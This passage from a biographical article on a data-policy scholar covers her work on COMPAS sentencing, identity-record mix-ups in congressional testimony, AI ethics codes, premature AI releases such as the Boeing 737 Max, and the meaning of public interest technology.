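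The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, according to Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing*. The denial left the Wisconsin decision in force but created no rule for other states. Wisconsin judges can consider COMPAS within the limits the decision set. Other states already had different rules by 2016. Kentucky, for example, required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, while West Virginia left it to their discretion.

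More recent efforts to regulate algorithmic evidence have focused on trials. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The rule would do little for someone in Loomis's position, because the rules of evidence generally don't apply at sentencing. The Wisconsin court gave the same reason for not deciding whether COMPAS would pass the test for scientific evidence at a trial.

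## Ethics, congressional testimony and public interest technology at NYU and Duke

Washington had left George Mason for New York University by February 2018, when she discussed the Loomis case with technology lawyers in Colorado. As an assistant professor of data policy at NYU's Steinhardt School, she taught graduate students about the management and ethics of data. According to NYU Steinhardt, her course Ethics of Data Science covers the history of informed consent, discrimination and privacy, and uses case studies to look at how organizations apply algorithms.

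She also started the Digital Interests Lab, in 2018 or 2020 depending on the source. Either year is possible, since Duke University dates the CAREER award that funded it to 2018. The Berkman Klein Center describes the lab in general terms as "centered on human empowerment, informed by history, and guided by theory". Her published work at NYU was more specific, and much of it concerned people whose records an organization gets wrong or whose interests its rules leave out.

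### Matching records to the right person

On September 12, 2019, Washington testified before the House Financial Services Committee's Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. The hearing was about how banks and other financial companies can verify people's identities online, and Washington discussed what happens when they misidentify someone.

A company that checks a loan applicant may use records from several institutions. A program has to decide which records belong to the applicant, usually by comparing names, birth dates and addresses. Washington pointed out in her written statement that large internet platforms have an easier task because their users help identify themselves by logging in. Financial institutions exchange data without involving customers, who may not find out that a stranger's debt has been added to their files.

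Washington asked the task force to imagine a system that works 99% of the time at a company with 10 million clients. It would fail for 100,000 of them, some of whom then couldn't get a mortgage or start a business. She said much of today's data technology began in marketing, where the worst result of a mistake is a useless coupon.

She used the birthday problem, a standard exercise in probability, to show why mix-ups are inevitable. In a room of 23 people, there is about a 50% chance that two share a birthday. The chance is this high because 23 people form 253 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of a match. With 75 people, the chance of a match is more than 99.9%.

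Adding a name and a birth year makes a match less likely, but matches still occur in large groups. Suppose 175 people in a state have the same name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. There are 21,900 possible dates and 15,225 pairs of people, so the chance that at least two of them share a full birth date is again about 50%. Yet any one of the 175 has less than a 1% chance of being in such a pair. A large database will therefore almost certainly contain such pairs, but most customers will never have the problem, so a company has little reason to prepare for it.

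Washington's main example was the novelist Lisa S. Davis, who for 18 years kept finding another woman in her official documents. Both women lived in New York State and had the same first, middle and last names and date of birth. Most systems would treat them as one person who had moved. They were of different races and lived in neighborhoods that were policed differently. Davis had papers showing who she was, but the people handling her case assumed she was lying and told her to plead guilty to traffic violations and pay.

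Washington called the other woman Davis's "data double", a term she took from the scholar Evelyn Ruppert. In her written statement she had used it differently, for the digital traces that imperfectly represent a person. The two meanings are connected, since Davis's traces were imperfect partly because they included the other woman's.

### What she recommended, and the other witnesses

Washington mainly recommended a procedure for disputing such errors. It would give people a fair hearing in organizations that tend to believe their computers over their customers, and it would show engineers what to fix. She said that engineers want this feedback, but that companies have little financial incentive to correct small errors, so a policy would give technical staff the leverage to spend time on them. She cited MiDAS, a Michigan system that had accused unemployed people of fraud and left them without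 recourse.

Washington expected some people to propose new regulation, such as an extension of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and others to prefer self-monitoring by industry. She saw some sense in both but thought neither addressed the central issue, which was that companies needed internal data policies that matched their values with their business models. For government, she recommended data standards so that investigators could trace a problem from one company to another. This fairly modest program left open who would decide a dispute and what evidence a customer would need.

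The other four witnesses worried more about the opposite error, in which a system accepts an impostor. Amy Walraven, who ran a fraud-prevention company, described "synthetic" identities, in which a criminal combines a real Social Security number with a different name and birth date. She said that criminals had exploited the protections that help victims of identity theft clear their records. This is a serious problem for Washington's proposal, because a procedure that someone like Davis can use easily may also be easy for a fraudster. Asking for more proof would help but would be hardest on people with few documents. Jeremy Grant of the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, gave the example of someone evicted from her home whose license, birth certificate and Social Security card end up in a box by the road.

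Grant wanted government agencies to confirm identities online. A customer opening a bank account could use an app to ask the motor vehicle department to confirm her identity to the bank. Andre Boysen described a Canadian network that let people prove who they were through their banks, and Valerie Abend of Accenture asked for a national privacy law. Grant's and Boysen's systems would involve the customer again, as Washington said internet platforms already did. But if the motor vehicle department had itself confused two drivers, the bank would receive the error as officially confirmed information.

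Representative Barry Loudermilk gave another example. He had taken a group to the White House, where security staff pulled aside a woman whose identical twin had the same full name and birthday. Their Social Security numbers differed by one digit. The chairman, Bill Foster, concluded that the twins differed only in their fingerprints and that some advanced form of biometrics was unavoidable. Grant was wary of new central databases because his own fingerprints had been stolen in a 2015 breach of government personnel files. Washington similarly warned in her written statement that when people are hard to identify in a system, the usual solution is to combine more databases, which makes individuals "entirely too visible".

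### Whose side are ethics codes on?

Technology companies and professional associations had meanwhile been publishing codes of ethics for data science and AI. Washington studied these codes with Rachel Kuo, a media researcher at NYU. One of them had received so many invitations to help write codes that she had begun to keep a list. In *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, Washington and Kuo (2020) took their question from the sociologist Howard Becker, whose 1967 essay "Whose Side Are We On?" argued that nobody can study people without personal and political sympathies.

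Becker also described a "hierarchy of credibility". People at the top of an institution get to define what is going on and what would be good for everyone. Those at the bottom know a lot from experience, but others dismiss what they say as complaining. Washington and Kuo applied this to COMPAS. A corrections department may buy the tool for efficiency and public safety, while a low-risk person from a neighborhood with many arrests may go to jail because of a wrong score. Becker advised following the reasoning of both sides.

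They chose fifteen codes. Five came from companies: Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and the data broker Acxiom. The other ten came from associations, ranging from the ACM, the main professional body for computing, to the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group. A team of seven read every document and coded it independently, looking for who was supposed to do what to whom, and met weekly to discuss their differences. Washington and Kuo then checked the team's impressions by counting words.

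| | Five corporate codes | Ten association codes |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 20,250 | 23,521 |
| "Consumer", "customer" or "client" | 122 | 27 |
| The same, per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Words about people | 1,560 | 1,791 |
| The same, per 1,000 words | 77 | 76 |

Companies and associations wrote about people equally often per 1,000 words, but companies were about five times as likely to refer to them as customers (rates calculated here from the published counts). Washington and Kuo concluded that the codes promised to benefit society but then described obligations to customers. The codes did not clearly address people who were not customers or whose needs had nothing to do with buying anything.

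The codes were also vague about who was responsible for harm. Google's used a general "we" ("we will design", "we will test"), and Intel's treated AI as an independent entity. Some advice suited a consultant who could turn down a job, but many technologists work for an organization that has the final say over what they build.

To learn how people with less power saw the issue, one of the researchers interviewed 30 community organizers for an hour each. One organizer, who campaigned against caste oppression, described a meeting between Dalit activists and Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. A photograph showed Dorsey holding a poster the activists had designed, with a slogan against upper-caste patriarchy. After online attacks, Twitter's head of legal affairs apologized to people who were offended and said the company had failed to be impartial. To the organizer, this impartiality meant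 siding with the people who were harassing the activists.

Washington and Kuo used the term "digital differential vulnerability" for the disproportionate harm that vulnerable groups bear when a technology pursues a single idea of the social good. They recommended that organizations write a separate document for their clients, make clear who holds power over a technology, and ask whether a social goal already belongs to a political process. Their model was the Algorithmic Justice League's Safe Face Pledge, which names specific risks of facial analysis and places the responsibility on organizations.

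The best objection is that the organizers' most detailed complaints were about Twitter and Facebook, and Washington and Kuo noted that neither company had issued an ethics code. The organizers' stories therefore can't show that codes fail vulnerable people, since a company with a better code might have behaved better. The word counts are also weak evidence, because Acxiom used "consumer" more than anyone else and may account for much of the difference.

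Part of the argument still holds despite this. Washington and Kuo presented the interviews as a supplement to show how far the codes' language was from the experience of people who depend on the technology. Several organizers also distrusted Google, which did have a code. The close reading doesn't depend on Acxiom either. If a code defines the public as a company's customers, it gives an organizer little to cite when she objects to the company's effects on her community. Researchers would have to study how technologists use the codes at work to find out whether better wording would change anything, and Washington and Kuo suggested interviewing technologists as a next step.

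They presented the paper in Barcelona in January 2020. The following month, Washington was a chair of the AI, Ethics, and Society conference in New York, run by two of the main associations in computing and AI. Duke University lists her as co-chair, while most of her biographies say she chaired it.

### Releasing AI too early

Later that year, Washington and the information systems scholar Lauren Rhue published *AI's Wide Open* (Rhue and Washington, 2020), a law review article about how organizations decide that a product is ready. It defined premature AI as a system that may pass internal tests but has little resilience in normal use. They were writing early in the coronavirus pandemic, when organizations were rushing to adapt existing tools. One company, for example, had turned a camera system for detecting guns into one for detecting fevers.

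Their main case was the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a new Airbus model, so it updated an old design and gave it larger engines, which could push the plane's nose up. An automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose back down when a single sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. Managers had refused to consider a second sensor, to limit changes to the design. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

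Rhue and Washington traced these technical faults to management. They drew three requirements from the case, which they thought should apply to any AI that affects the public:

- it should rely on many sensors and signals
- a broad range of people should contribute to it, unlike at Boeing, where employees worked on narrow parts of the plane without seeing how they affected the rest
- the last person in the chain, such as the pilot, should be able to understand what it is doing

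Rhue and Washington were skeptical of companies that keep a human "on the loop", where the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the employee at the wheel had less than two seconds to react, and the car had no way to alert her. Rhue and Washington argued that if people can't realistically respond in time, the company should accept liability and provide another safeguard.

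Many engineers would call MCAS ordinary flight-control software, since it learned nothing and followed a fixed rule. Rhue and Washington treated it as AI, relying on the broad definitions in federal law. The label matters less than it seems, because their argument is about managers who overrule technical concerns, which can happen with any automated system. But because MCAS was not a learning system, the crashes are better evidence for outside testing of safety-critical software in general than for special rules on AI.

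### Defining the public interest

Washington had described herself to Congress as a public interest technologist, and over the next few years she wrote more about what that involved. In a 2022 opinion piece for The Hill, listed by Duke University, she compared technologists "who build demos and disappear" to a lawyer who argues a case for one day. The same year she co-wrote a conference paper on the ethics of benchmarks, the standard datasets researchers use to compare AI systems. The paper used ideas from public health and ethnic studies to examine datasets such as ImageNet, a large set of labeled pictures.

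Oxford University Press published her book *Ethical Data Science: Prediction in the Public Interest*, probably in late 2023. Duke dates it January 1, 2023, but NYU Steinhardt's profile listed it as forthcoming that winter. The book's focus may have changed as she wrote it. The Future of Privacy Forum, where she was a senior fellow, said she would spend the fellowship finishing a book on regulatory responses to data innovation.

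The published book starts from the conflict that predictive data science, often regarded as a public good, can create between human needs and the financial interests of those who run large digital infrastructures. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, defendants' interests conflicted with those of the tool's vendor and buyers. Washington asks whether predictive data science can serve the public, and draws on other disciplines and earlier research practices to show how to make better predictions.

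In 2024 Washington wrote two pieces with Joanne Cheung about what the public interest is: a short one for a Data & Society series on keywords and a longer essay, "Towards defining the public interest in technology". The first discussed the imbalances of power and the social hierarchies within the concept. The second looked at how people had historically shared open space, transportation networks and policy mandates. Washington and Cheung argued that there is a spectrum of ways to serve the public, even though "the public interest" sounds like one thing.

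Transportation shows why. A city with forty buses can run them every few minutes on its busiest streets, where they carry the most passengers, or send some to outlying districts, where fewer people ride but many have no car. Each plan serves the public, and passenger data cannot determine which is right. A technologist who says that an app is in the public interest has usually made a similar choice, perhaps without noticing. Washington and Cheung asked technologists to spell out what they mean by the term and to adopt stronger principles of inclusion and transparency. Their request goes a step further than the ethics codes paper, in which Washington and Kuo mainly showed that a single public benefit was a convenient assumption.

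### Stanford and Duke

Washington was a fellow at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in 2024–2025 and moved to Duke in 2025. That year she was one of four Duke scholars to receive the university's Langford Lectureship, which recognizes teaching, service and research with interdisciplinary appeal. Each recipient gives a lecture to the faculty. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy says she has advised federal regulators on digital assets, but it doesn't name the agencies.

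Washington, a former faculty fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, leads a working group there on public interest technology with Fran Berman. She was on EPIC's academic advisory board when she testified in 2019, and now serves on the board of EPIC itself.

In her interview with Sanford, Washington called technology "a powerful mechanism of distribution" and said governance had to keep up with a faster pace, additional sources of power and "unexpected forms of control". She was speaking about the digital environment as a whole, not any particular kind of AI. An undated conference paper on Duke's list more specifically addresses how AI disrupts institutions, given that AI links platforms, governments, corporations and finance in ways that blur the boundary between public and private.

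According to the Berkman Klein Center, her 2025 publication "Machine-Readable Legitimacy" draws on her work at Congress and reflects her interest in how government documents become government data. The XML labels that Washington and Griffith had studied in 2007 matter more when programs read the documents. A program that collects thousands of bills uses the label naming each bill's sponsor without checking it against the document, as a person who doubted it could. If a clerk has entered the wrong name, every website that reuses the file will repeat it.
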